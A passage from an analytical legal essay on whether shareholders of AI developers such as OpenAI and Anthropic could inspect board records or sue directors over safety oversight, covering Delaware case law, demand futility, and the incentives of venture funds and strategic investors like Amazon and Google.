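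Two weeks later, Magistrate Wright (2025) explained the new rules more fully in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*. Robert Moran was the former chief executive and largest outside stockholder of Unation, a Florida company that helps people find local events. He alleged that the chairman had refused to show him detailed accounts even when Moran was running the company. He had bought shares at $6 each and later learned that Unation was selling new ones at $3. After resigning, he asked for twelve categories of records. Unation refused, and when he sued, it never sent a lawyer to court.

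Wright awarded Moran nearly everything he sought. Wright held that a demand is specific enough if the company can understand why the stockholder wants to inspect and what to look for. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*, a functional equivalent is one or more documents from which a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things as from the missing record. Moran could therefore have tax returns and valuation papers in place of missing accounts. A stockholder has a compelling need if the records are pivotal to her purpose and she can't get the information from the nine listed kinds of records or anywhere else.

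That test could help Adler. If Tarn's minutes record only that the board "received a safety memo", the memo is pivotal and nothing else on the list would show her its contents. But *Moran* is a weak guide to a dispute with a large AI developer, because Unation defaulted and Wright therefore took Moran's factual allegations as true. A developer with good lawyers would contest each one.

Shareholders challenged SB 21 as unconstitutional, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway* in February 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that the decision covers the parts of the law that protect certain deals in which directors or controlling stockholders have a conflict of interest. Wright noted that the challengers had not attacked the law's changes to the inspection rules, so those stayed in force whatever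 the outcome.

### JUUL Labs and the signed waiver

An employee may have waived the right to inspect company records before owning any shares. Daniel Grove worked for JUUL Labs, a private e-cigarette company based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware. In August 2017 he electronically accepted options on 20,000 shares, and in February 2018 he bought 5,000 of them.

In the standard forms he signed, Grove gave up his rights to inspect records under section 220 until JUUL sold stock to the public. He also promised not to bring, or voluntarily help with, any legal action to use those rights. In December 2019, after leaving the company, he asked for records under section 1601 of California's corporations code, which covers companies with their main office in California, wherever they are incorporated. JUUL sued him in Delaware ten days later, and he sued JUUL in San Francisco the day after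 that.

In *JUUL Labs, Inc. v. Grove* (2020), Vice Chancellor Laster first decided that the waiver did not cover the California request. A waiver of a statutory right has to be clear, and JUUL's forms defined inspection rights only by reference to section 220. JUUL pointed out that the forms barred Grove from using his rights under section 220 "or otherwise", but Laster read those words as describing how Grove might use the rights, not as adding other rights to the waiver. He also considered two versions of a broader agreement among JUUL's investors, which ruled out all other inspection rights but bound only investors named in an attached list that did not include Grove.

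Grove lost anyway. Under the internal affairs doctrine, only the state of incorporation regulates dealings between a company and its stockholders, so that a company doesn't face different rules in every state where it does business. Laster held that the doctrine covers inspection rights. Grove could therefore inspect JUUL's records only under Delaware law, and JUUL's charter required him to bring any such case in the Court of Chancery.

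Laster did not decide whether Grove's waiver of his Delaware rights was valid, because Grove hadn't yet made a demand under Delaware law. He noted that Delaware judges had historically rejected attempts to limit inspection rights. In 1926, a court struck down a charter term that let an oil company's directors refuse inspection to any stockholder. But he also noted that Delaware lets people waive many other important rights, even constitutional ones.

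The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the argument for waivers a year later in *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021). It held that investors in a private company could give up a different right, the right to have a court value their shares in a merger. But those investors were sophisticated, had lawyers and had bargained over the terms. A judge could distinguish the case of an employee who clicked through a standard form without a lawyer or any bargaining, and who may not know what section 220 is.

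Legal scholars have mostly worried about these terms. Anat Alon-Beck's *Bargaining Inequality* (2022) argues that when large startups make employees waive inspection rights to receive stock, the employees can't judge what their pay is worth. Jill Fisch's *Stealth Governance* criticises startups for moving important governance rules into private stockholder agreements, which are harder for outsiders to see than a charter. Laster cited Verity Winship's *Shareholder Litigation by Contract*, which examines how companies use their own documents to shape shareholder suits.

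OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a former employee with a similar waiver could try a California court. Orrick's *Delaware Chancery Court Rules on Inspection Rights to Books and Records* (2020) notes that Grove might have done better there if JUUL's charter hadn't let the company bring the dispute to Delaware. In 1983, a California appeals court allowed inspection of a Delaware company's records under California law, a decision Laster thought was wrong.

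A waiver like Grove's expires when the company goes public, so anyone at Anthropic who had signed one would have regained her inspection rights in November. It would still apply at OpenAI. Giving them up does not itself stop a shareholder from bringing a derivative suit, but she would have to write her complaint without the minutes.

### Disqualifying half the board

Even a shareholder with good evidence faces the demand requirement. She can ask the board to sue, but by asking she concedes that the directors can decide the matter properly. If they refuse, she has to show that they refused wrongfully, which is very hard. Most plaintiffs therefore skip the request and argue that it would have been futile.

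The test comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook had spent about $90 million on a lawsuit over a plan to issue new stock, which it then dropped, and a union pension fund wanted the directors to repay the money. The Delaware Supreme Court told judges to put three questions about each director:

1. Did she receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
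2. Does she face a substantial likelihood of liability for it?
3. Does she lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

A director is disqualified if the answer to any of the questions is yes. The suit can go ahead if at least half the board is disqualified. The pension fund lost because it could not disqualify enough of Facebook's nine directors.

Suppose Tarn's board has ten members when Adler files her complaint, and several directors who saw the memos have already left. Adler needs to disqualify five of those ten members.

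The head of sales sits on the board and received a $3 million bonus for keeping the waterworks contracts running while the model was exceeding the chlorine limit. He benefited personally, so he is the first director Adler can count. Three other directors attended every meeting at which the board received a memo, and the minutes show that they did nothing. They face a substantial likelihood of liability for bad faith, which brings Adler's count to four. A fifth director joined after the accident and did nothing wrong, but she earns her living as chief executive of a company owned by one of those three. A judge could reasonably doubt that she would vote to sue him, because he can fire her.

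The other five directors joined late and have no close ties to anyone involved. Adler has disqualified exactly half the board, which is enough to get past it, because five votes out of ten can't authorise a lawsuit.

Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the fifth director had only worked with one of the three directors years ago, Adler would have four directors, one too few, and the judge would dismiss the case however badly those four had behaved. If Tarn had appointed an eleventh, independent director before Adler filed, she would have needed six. If the minutes showed that the three had been careless but had not acted in bad faith, the usual charter clause would shield them from damages, so they would face no substantial likelihood of liability. Adler could then no longer count those three, and probably not the fifth director either.

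The third question is especially hard to answer at a private company. Listed companies publish information about their directors' other jobs and dealings with the company, but a shareholder of a private company may have to rely on the press to learn who invested in whose startup. If the directors never filled in independence questionnaires, a court cannot order the company to produce a substitute.

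### T-Mobile's pooled customer data

A suit against the directors of T-Mobile US, the American phone company, failed for lack of this kind of detail. Jenna Harper, a stockholder, alleged that in 2018 T-Mobile's German parent, Deutsche Telekom, imposed a programme to pool customer data from its subsidiaries, partly to improve Deutsche Telekom's machine-learning models. She argued that keeping so much data behind shared credentials made T-Mobile an easy target. In August 2021 a hacker got in through an unprotected router and reached more than 100 servers. T-Mobile agreed to pay $500 million to settle the customers' lawsuits.

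In *Harper v. Sievert*, Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2024) dismissed Harper's suit even though the defendants conceded, for the purposes of their motion, that most of the board was not independent of Deutsche Telekom. The board had fourteen directors when Harper sued, so she needed to disqualify seven. Her lawyers relied only on the third question, so she had to show that Deutsche Telekom had gained something from the alleged misconduct. She had no specific facts showing that it had ordered T-Mobile to pool the data or had ever used the data. Glasscock also wondered why a majority owner would want to put its own investment at risk.

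Harper had not asked for T-Mobile's records under section 220. Her evidence came from public sources, including YouTube videos of two talks by a former Deutsche Telekom employee and a slide from a 2018 meeting of the parent's supervisory board. None of it showed that T-Mobile's directors had considered the programme. Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile Data Aggregation Concerns Probed by Delaware High Court* (2025) reported that Justice Karen Valihura said at the appeal hearing that the videos were not enough. Less than three weeks after the hearing, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Harper v. Sievert* (2025) affirmed the dismissal for the reasons Glasscock had given.

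Board minutes might not have saved the case, since they might have shown that nothing improper happened. But the public record gave Harper too little information, even though she was suing a listed company with about 100 million customers. A shareholder of a private AI developer would usually start with less public information than she had.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI looks at first like an easier target for a lawsuit because its board overlaps with that of the foundation that controls it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, also sat on the company's board. The membership of either board may have changed since then.

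Because of the overlap, the directors owe duties to both organisations, which makes it easy to argue that they are not independent of the foundation. But under *Harper*, the shareholder would also have to show that the foundation gained something from the misconduct or faces liability for it. If OpenAI released a model recklessly and paid out billions as a result, the foundation would lose money along with everyone else, because it owns more than a fifth of the company. The overlap would help much more if, instead of bringing an oversight claim, the shareholder claimed that the directors had moved company money to the foundation on unfair terms.

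A safety suit would therefore probably depend on the second question, whether the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. On a board of eight, the shareholder would need to disqualify four. She could disqualify all eight if they had received the same warnings and ignored them, but she might not disqualify any if she couldn't prove that they knew.

The overlap could help her prove it, because a director who hears about a danger at a foundation meeting still knows about it at the company's meeting. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, is a committee of the foundation's board. Section 220 lets a stockholder inspect the records of her own company and, within limits, its subsidiaries. The foundation is neither, so she probably has no right to see that committee's minutes unless someone passed them to the company's board.

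## Venture funds and what a suit is worth to them

A shareholder who could clear all these legal hurdles may still not want to sue. Much of her decision comes down to money, and a simple rule covers it. She should sue if

p × s × R > c + L

Here p is the chance of success, s is her share of the company, R is what the company recovers after legal fees, c is her own costs and L is the harm the suit does to her relationships. Success usually means a settlement, because few of these cases reach a judgment.

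Suppose a suit has a 10% chance of recovering $200 million from a company's directors and their insurers, and the lawyers keep 25% of any recovery. If the suit succeeds, the company gets $150 million, and a shareholder with 0.5% of the company is $750,000 better off. A 10% chance of that is worth $75,000 to her.

Her lawyers usually charge nothing unless they win, so they take a case if the fee they expect is larger than what the case will cost them. The fee here would be $50 million, and a 10% chance of it is worth $5 million. A firm that expected to put in $2 million worth of work would take the case even if the chance of winning were only 5%. Lawyers can earn a fee even when the company gets no money, as in the original *Caremark* settlement, where Chancellor Allen awarded the shareholders' lawyers more than $800,000.

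So a lawyer would be willing to bring this case, but she needs a client who owns shares. An expected $75,000 is enough for a client who has nothing to lose by suing, but not for one who might lose her job or her place in the company's next funding round.

### How lawyers find clients at listed companies

Law firms that specialise in shareholder suits watch for sudden falls in share prices, then issue press releases inviting shareholders to call. Many also monitor pension funds' investments for free and tell a fund when it may have a claim. A big pension fund owns a little of almost every large listed company, so it probably held shares when the directors did wrong. It also has no relationship with the managers to protect, which makes L close to zero. Pension and benefit funds for firefighters, electricians and Teamsters have brought derivative suits at Marriott, GoDaddy and the drug distributor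 AmerisourceBergen.

Some individuals sue repeatedly. Harry Lewis, who lost his standing when DuPont took over Conoco, was also the plaintiff in *Aronson v. Lewis*, a leading 1984 decision about a car-park company.

Lawyers also get help from people who trade the shares. Wansley (2022) points out in *Taming Unicorns* that short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a reason to dig up misconduct at listed companies and publish it. Wansley's summary of the article, also titled *Taming Unicorns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), gives the example of Nikola, an electric truck company that listed in 2020. A short seller showed that Nikola had filmed its prototype rolling down a hill in neutral to make it look as if it could drive at speed. The shares lost more than half their value. Wansley doubts that anyone would have found out if Nikola had stayed private.

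A private company has no daily share price to fall, and a lawyer can't easily find out who its shareholders are. Many startups also keep some control over who their shareholders are by reserving the right to buy any shares that a holder wants to sell, according to Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*. One reason the paper gives is that a hostile shareholder could demand records or sue the directors.

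Pension funds invest in startups mostly through venture funds. The venture fund is the stockholder, so it decides whether to sue. A pension fund that would sue the directors of a listed company has no standing to sue the startup's directors. That leaves a lawyer looking for a client at a private company mainly with employees, other companies that have invested, and the venture funds themselves.

### What a venture fund stands to gain and lose

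A venture fund raises money from institutions, buys stakes in perhaps 20 or 30 startups and tries to sell all the stakes within about ten years. The firm that runs it typically charges around 2% of the money each year and keeps a fifth of the profits.

A fund is a better plaintiff than most on the left side of the rule, but the right side is a problem. In the example, a fund that owns 10% of the company would have an expected gain of $1.5 million, twenty times the small shareholder's.

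A venture fund with a partner on the developer's board would have to sue that partner along with the other directors, or explain why it hadn't. It also has easier ways to deal with a reckless chief executive, because its partner can argue with him, vote to replace him or tell the fund not to put in more money. When this works, outsiders don't hear about it, so the fact that funds rarely sue doesn't show that they do nothing.

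This reason is weaker at OpenAI. The foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so a fund that invests there doesn't normally have a partner on the board to protect. It also doesn't have a partner who can complain to the other directors, so a lawsuit is one of the few formal tools it has left.

A venture fund that sues a founder may also put off the founders of other companies, and good startups can often choose between investors. Some venture firms advertise their loyalty to founders. Founders Fund, one of the firms that OpenAI expects to invest in its current round, has ruled out replacing a founder with an outside chief executive, according to a book that Broughman and Wansley cite.

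Atanasov, Ivanov and Litvak (2012), in *Reputation and Opportunistic Behavior in the VC Industry*, tried to measure what a lawsuit does to a venture firm's reputation. They matched American venture firms that had been sued with similar firms that had not, and compared how the two groups' business changed after the lawsuit. The sued firms did fewer deals, raised smaller funds and invested alongside fewer other firms. On average, their fundraising fell by between $380 million and $690 million relative to their peers. Suits by founders did more than three times as much damage as other suits, especially when the founder won.

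A firm that charges 2% a year for ten years loses about $76 million in fees if it raises $380 million less. The fund with a 10% stake expected to gain $1.5 million from suing. If suing carried even a 2% chance of losing that $76 million, the expected loss would be about $1.52 million, and the fund would do better not to sue.

However, the firms in this study were defendants, so it did not measure what happens to venture capitalists who sue founders, though Broughman and Wansley cite it as evidence that they suffer for it. A founder may avoid a firm that cheated another founder but not mind one that sued a founder for cheating. Despite the matching, some firms may also have already been in decline, which could have led to both the lawsuits and the smaller funds.

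An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Litigation on Venture Capitalist Reputation*, gives Broughman and Wansley slightly more support. Atanasov, Ivanov and Litvak started from more than 177 lawsuits involving venture capitalists. They found that firms involved in lawsuits later raised less money, even though plaintiffs lost most of the cases, and that defendants suffered most. This suggests firms on the other side may have lost something too, but less.

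### Selling the company

A venture fund makes its money when a startup goes public or another company buys it. Pending litigation makes both harder, since underwriters and buyers ask about it. If the fund waits until after an acquisition, it usually loses standing to sue. So the fund would have to sue when a lawsuit could most reduce the price of its own shares.

A fund with $5 billion of OpenAI stock at the reported valuation of $1.25 trillion would own 0.4% of the company. Its expected gain from the suit described above would be $60,000. If the suit lowered the value of its stock by 0.1% before OpenAI's planned listing in 2027, the fund would lose $5 million. The amount directors and their insurers can pay is limited and doesn't grow with the company, so a derivative suit is worth very little to investors in a company this big.

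Broughman and Wansley argue that a sale of the company is the only kind of startup board decision that can be worth suing over, because a shareholder can work out what each option would have paid her. Their main example is *In re Trados* (2013), about a translation-software company that sold for $60 million. Its managers got $7.8 million, investors with preferred stock got the other $52.2 million, and the common shareholders got nothing. The plaintiff, a former employee with about 5% of the stock, lost because the court found that his shares had been worth nothing before the sale either.

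### Why funds like risk

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups. If they all grow cautiously, each returns $20 million, and the fund gets $400 million. If they all gamble, each has a 10% chance of returning $400 million and otherwise returns nothing. On average, two succeed and the fund gets $800 million. The fund might well prefer the gambles, even though there is about a one-in-eight chance that all 20 fail. A founder whose whole fortune is in one of these companies would probably rather be cautious, because she has a 90% chance of losing it if the company gambles.

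Broughman and Wansley think that venture capitalists use an unspoken bargain to get founders to gamble. In return for taking the risk, the fund lets the founder sell some shares early, keeps her in her job when things go badly and helps her find a new one if the company fails. People outside the bargain, such as the public, bear some of the risk and get nothing for it.

Wansley also argues that a fund barely cares whether a startup collapses in scandal or never finds customers. The fund expects most of its companies to do badly, and its loss is the same in both cases.

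This is a good explanation of why a fund might not look for problems in advance, but not of why it wouldn't sue afterwards. Once Tarn has paid its $400 million penalty, a share of the recovery is worth the same to a fund with 20 startups as to a fund with one. The argument also fits young startups better than OpenAI. For a fund that invested early, OpenAI is already the rare success whose returns cover the losses on its failures, and a scandal there could destroy most of the fund's profit.

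### Benchmark sues Uber's founder

Uber was a winner of this kind for the venture firm Benchmark. Benchmark owned 13% of the ride-hailing company, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Ex-Uber CEO Travis Kalanick sued for fraud by major investor* (2017), and Broughman and Wansley put that stake at several billion dollars.

By 2017 Benchmark thought Uber's co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, was wrecking the company. In June one of its partners, Bill Gurley, got four other major shareholders to back a letter asking Kalanick to resign. Fortune (2017) reported that the letter cited a trade-secrets lawsuit by the self-driving car company Waymo and Greyball, software Uber had used to deceive officials trying to catch drivers who broke the law. Kalanick resigned as chief executive but stayed on the board. He still had about 10% of the stock and 16% of the votes, according to an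 article summarised by Stanford Law School.

In August 2017 Benchmark sued Kalanick in the Court of Chancery. The year before, Uber had created three new board seats and let him decide who filled them, and he had since taken one himself. Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017) accused him of fraud, breach of contract and breach of his duties as a director. It alleged that he had misled Benchmark to gain control of the seats, and asked the court to remove him from the board.

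The decision rule can account for this suit if R includes any rise in the company's value as well as money from the defendant. If removing Kalanick made a $5 billion stake worth 2% more, Benchmark would gain $100 million, and a one-in-four chance of that is worth $25 million. An oversight claim offers much less prospect of such a gain, because it is mainly a claim for damages over something that has already happened.

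The day after Benchmark sued, one founder said he wouldn't take its money, and a venture capitalist said he wouldn't take Gurley's "to start a McDonalds franchise at this point". These comments came too early to show whether founders kept away for long. Benchmark said it had never sued a founder before.

Within three weeks a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration. Benchmark dropped it in January 2018, when a group led by SoftBank bought a large stake in Uber and Kalanick sold $1.4 billion of his shares.

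So a venture fund will sue a famous founder if it has enough money at stake. But Benchmark sued only Kalanick, and on its own behalf. An oversight claim over Greyball would have been against Uber's board, on which Gurley had sat for years.

### Promising not to sue

Some funds have signed a covenant not to sue, which is a contractual promise not to bring certain claims. In *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al.*, Laster (2023) had to decide to what extent such a promise is enforceable.

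Funds run by two venture firms, New Enterprise Associates (NEA) and Core Capital, had put almost $39 million into Fugue, a cloud-security startup. By early 2021 Fugue was short of cash and had failed to find a buyer. George Rich, an investor, agreed to lead a group that would put in about $8 million, but only if the funds exchanged their preferred stock for common stock and signed a voting agreement. In it, they promised to go along with any later sale of the company that met eight conditions and not to sue Rich or his associates over it, even for breach of fiduciary duty (the duties of care and loyalty). The funds declined an offer to join Rich's group.

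A possible buyer got in touch within months. Fugue's two independent directors resigned, leaving three directors: Rich, one of his fellow investors, and the chief executive. A week later they approved selling more preferred stock, some of it to Rich and his fellow investor, at the price Rich had negotiated when the company was desperate. They also granted themselves options. Fugue was then sold for $120 million, and the funds sued. Like the children in *Harris*, they argued that the sale had wiped out derivative claims over these deals and that they had received nothing for the loss.

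Laster held that the promise was valid because it covered one specific kind of transaction and the funds were experienced investors who understood it and had agreed to it to get Rich's money. But it couldn't protect anyone who had intentionally harmed the company. The funds had alleged facts that pointed to bad faith, so he let the case continue. He added that a promise never to sue for any breach of fiduciary duty would be "a non-starter". Even a narrow promise would probably be unreasonable if it bound ordinary retail investors.

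An oversight claim has to allege bad faith, so a fund probably can't sign away its right to bring a well-founded one. Many funds may have promised not to sue, as Fugue's investors did, because the National Venture Capital Association's model agreement has a similar clause. But that clause covers suits over a sale of the company, and only a much broader one would cover suits over a board that ignored safety warnings.

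The funds sued Fugue's chief executive as well as Rich, so they probably don't have a strict rule against suing the people they back. They sued after the sale, when they no longer had to work with the chief executive and knew how much money there was to divide.

### When the funds are the defendants

People sue venture funds fairly often. Cable and Strauss (2026), in *A Fresh Look at VC Litigation*, searched court records for venture firms active between 2014 and 2025 and found that nearly 25% had been in a lawsuit, on either side. *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*, another summary of their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that claims for breach of fiduciary duty eventually made up almost 40% of the lawsuits. Bigger firms were more likely to be sued. Cable and Strauss think plaintiffs sue funds because a failed startup has no money left. For example, a former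 employee of the startup Teespring couldn't collect on a judgment against it, so he brought a suit that also named one of its investors, a fund linked to Sam Altman.

Their count leaves out suits that name only a fund's partner on a startup's board, which are the closest to an oversight claim. In *Shafi v. Chien*, Vice Chancellor Will (2025) dealt with a suit against both the partners and their funds. IRL was a social media app that raised $170 million in 2021, $150 million of it from SoftBank. After reports that many of its users were bots, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began investigating. Three directors from venture firms suspended the founder, Abraham Shafi, as chief executive. The board closed the company in June 2023, citing a consultant's finding that 95% of users were bots. The funds' preferred stock had to be paid first, so IRL's remaining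 $40 million would go to preferred shareholders and none to the founders.

Shafi and a co-founder sued the three directors on IRL's behalf. Will allowed the claim to proceed without a demand on the board because the three held half of the board's votes and faced a substantial likelihood of liability if, as the founders alleged, they had considered only the preferred shareholders. They had set up IRL LIQUIDATION, LLC before they received the consultant's report. Will did not decide whether the users were real.

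The founders had also argued that venture capitalists drop any company that won't be a huge success, and that they care too much about their reputations. Will rejected both arguments because the founders had no specific facts about these directors. A shareholder of an AI developer therefore couldn't disqualify a fund's partner by quoting Broughman and Wansley on what venture capitalists want. The shareholder would need evidence such as an email in which the partner told his firm that a safety delay would hurt its returns.

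Will dismissed the claim that the funds were automatically liable for what their partners did on the board. A fund can still be liable if it knowingly helps a director breach his duties, but the founders hadn't alleged that. Funds therefore have less reason to worry about a partner who ignores warnings, since he may face a claim but the fund usually won't.

SoftBank had already sued Shafi in California, five weeks after IRL closed, alleging that he had lied about the number of users to get its $150 million. In 2024 a federal judge let its fraud claims go ahead. SoftBank was suing for its own loss, so it would keep the whole recovery (s = 100% in the rule), less its lawyers' fees. An investor that thinks an AI developer misled it about safety would usually do better with a suit like this than with a derivative suit, in which it would bear all the damage to its relationships but get only a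 small share of the money.

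## Strategic investors with commercial ties

Unlike a venture fund, a strategic investor also does business with the developer, and that business can be worth far more than anything a court would award. Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud computing.

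### What the investors own and sell

Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest outside shareholder and one of its two largest suppliers. As part of the October 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the same source. Anthropic accounts for $110 billion of that, leaving about $138 billion from OpenAI.

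In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion and that SoftBank and Nvidia would invest $30 billion each. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI models. At the $852 billion valuation that followed, Amazon's full investment would buy about 6% of OpenAI and Nvidia's about 3.5%. SoftBank had invested earlier and expected to own about 13% in total. It is also a customer and agreed in 2025 to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products.

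At Anthropic, seven suppliers bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the stake each one received. Nvidia paid $10 billion for 0.91% of the company, and Microsoft paid $1 billion for about 0.09%.

| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic at listing | What it sells to them or buys from them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
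| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, since diluted | About 0.1% | Cloud computing: $250 billion to OpenAI, at least $47.2 billion to Anthropic |
| Amazon | About 6% once it has bought all its shares | 14.6%, non-voting | Cloud computing: about $138 billion to OpenAI, at least $110 billion to Anthropic |
| Google | None disclosed | 13.4%, non-voting | Cloud computing: at least $121.3 billion to Anthropic |
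| Nvidia | About 3.5% | 0.91% | Chips, largely through the cloud companies |
| SoftBank | About 13% expected in February 2026 | None disclosed | Buys OpenAI's products and is a partner in its data centres |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg's report on the final prospectus. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

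### Revenue targets and ownership caps

Google and Amazon invested in stages. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement in which Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to the additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and if Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the funding tied to it.

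Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets in the past, but it redacted the figures in the exhibits to its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Rijo puts the revenue-linked money at $30 billion, probably by including the first $10 billion. At the listing, Google exercised an option to buy another $10 billion of shares, which reduced the $20 billion by the same amount, so about $10 billion should still be available.

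Suppose Anthropic's safety staff find that a new model is unusually good at attacking power grids, and the board delays its release for six months. If revenue then falls below a target, Google can withhold its money, whereas it would have to pay if the board released the model on time. This gives the board a reason not to delay, though probably a weak one, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public at its listing. Amazon's agreement instead offers up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, which become available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

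Amazon's stake is also capped at 12%. Much of its early investment was in notes that convert into about 1.84 billion shares, and it can't convert any that would take it over the cap. At the listing, notes for about 293 million shares converted. At the end of each quarter, more will convert if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic will repay any that remain in cash when they fall due.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic despite a cap of 12%. The cap most likely uses a wider share count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. On the widest count in the prospectus, about 18.1 billion shares, Amazon's stake is under 11%.

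Google has a similar cap of 14.99%. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if Google's purchase at the listing had taken it over a contractual limit, the excess money would have gone into a note instead of shares. Each investor can waive its own cap, but Amazon chose not to, which suggests that the caps suit the investors. A larger stake might attract scrutiny from competition regulators. DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* reported that the US Justice Department had at one point proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

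The cap does little to reduce Amazon's incentive to sue. Amazon needs only one share to have standing. Because its notes convert into a fixed number of shares, it already gains or loses with the value of nearly all of the 23.6% stake it could eventually own.

### What Amazon would gain and lose by suing

The suit in the previous section had a 10% chance of bringing the company $150 million after legal fees. If that company were Anthropic, Amazon's expected gain from its 14.6% stake would be about $2.2 million. The stake was worth about $161 billion at the listing price. If suing lowered that price by 0.002%, Amazon would lose more than it expected to gain.

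Amazon could expect to gain little from a suit against Anthropic's directors relative to the value of its stake, even though an investor this big loses the most when directors fail. If a scandal cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, Amazon would lose $32 billion, far more than the directors and their insurers could ever repay. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who sit on Anthropic's board, own shares worth billions of dollars, so a judgment against them could yield more than the usual insurance. But even if Anthropic had a 10% chance of recovering $4 billion after fees, Amazon's expected gain would be $58 million, less than it would lose if its Anthropic shares fell by 0.04%.

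A suit would do less damage to the value of an investor's stake if the scandal had already lowered the share price. Suing could also be worthwhile if it raised the company's value, as Benchmark hoped its suit would at Uber. But Amazon can't vote its Anthropic shares, and an oversight claim wouldn't normally let it choose new directors.

Commercial contracts are less of an obstacle to suing than they look, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing power. It can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, except that it can also cancel some Microsoft capacity if it is never delivered. The board therefore couldn't cancel Amazon's contract to punish it for suing.

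Amazon or Google would put its next contract with Anthropic at risk by suing the company's directors. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to pay between $125 billion and $150 billion for more computing on Google's own chips, with delivery between 2028 and 2031, and that the total depends on prices and on how much capacity arrives. Google would presumably like the talks over that purchase to be friendly. Microsoft may have more to fear from suing OpenAI's directors, since most of OpenAI's contracts have no publicly disclosed cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire.

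A lawsuit could also embarrass the investor. Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a joint board that reviewed the safety of new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it in 2024. If Microsoft sued OpenAI's directors for ignoring safety reviews, the directors' lawyers would ask about the India test, and Microsoft would have to hand over its own emails.

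A court might not let some of these investors bring the suit. Delaware judges can disqualify a derivative plaintiff whose economic interests conflict with those of the other shareholders, under a test the Court of Chancery set out in *Youngman v. Tahmoush* (1983). A hypothetical conflict is not enough. Google sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, so Anthropic's directors would have a good argument that Google was using the suit to hurt a rival.

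They would make the same argument if Google asked to inspect the minutes of board meetings about unreleased models. A judge could limit who at Google saw the minutes, but might also doubt that Google had a proper purpose.

The date an investor bought its shares also limits what it can sue over. The shares Nvidia and Microsoft bought at Anthropic's listing don't entitle them to sue over anything the directors did before the listing. Amazon has held shares in OpenAI only since 2026, so it can't sue over OpenAI's earlier decisions.

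### Pressure without a lawsuit

A large investor often doesn't need to sue, because it can refuse to pay. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) includes the letter in which it committed to invest in OpenAI. Amazon first bought about 21.8 million preferred shares, worth $15 billion. It promised to buy another 50.9 million, worth $35 billion, if OpenAI had kept its promises in all material respects and what it had told investors about itself was still broadly true. Other conditions, which Amazon redacted, concerned the two companies' commercial agreements.

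A threat to withhold $35 billion would worry a board far more than an oversight claim that its insurers would probably settle. If OpenAI broke the agreement, Amazon could also sue for breach and keep whatever it recovered, up to a limit. Amazon's rights under its cloud contracts are separate and don't count towards that limit.

A contract can impose the penalty automatically. The chip company Broadcom, which also bought $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, accepts notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for equipment. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year.

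Investors could use these rights to discipline a board, but mostly over money. The published conditions concern revenue, computing capacity, solvency and compliance with the contract. An investor that withholds money over missed revenue targets is pushing the board to sell more. However, a redacted condition could concern safety, and a developer that broke a safety law might also breach a general promise to obey the law.

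There is little public evidence that these investors have pressed for better safety oversight. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, evidently raised concerns about at least one Anthropic model (The Information, *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*). But raising concerns about one model is different from asking the board to oversee safety more closely, and Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it sells models that compete with Claude.

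Microsoft pressed for a change in governance after OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in 2023. It got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. It seems to have wanted to avoid further surprises, not necessarily to make models safer. Google had neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic in 2025.

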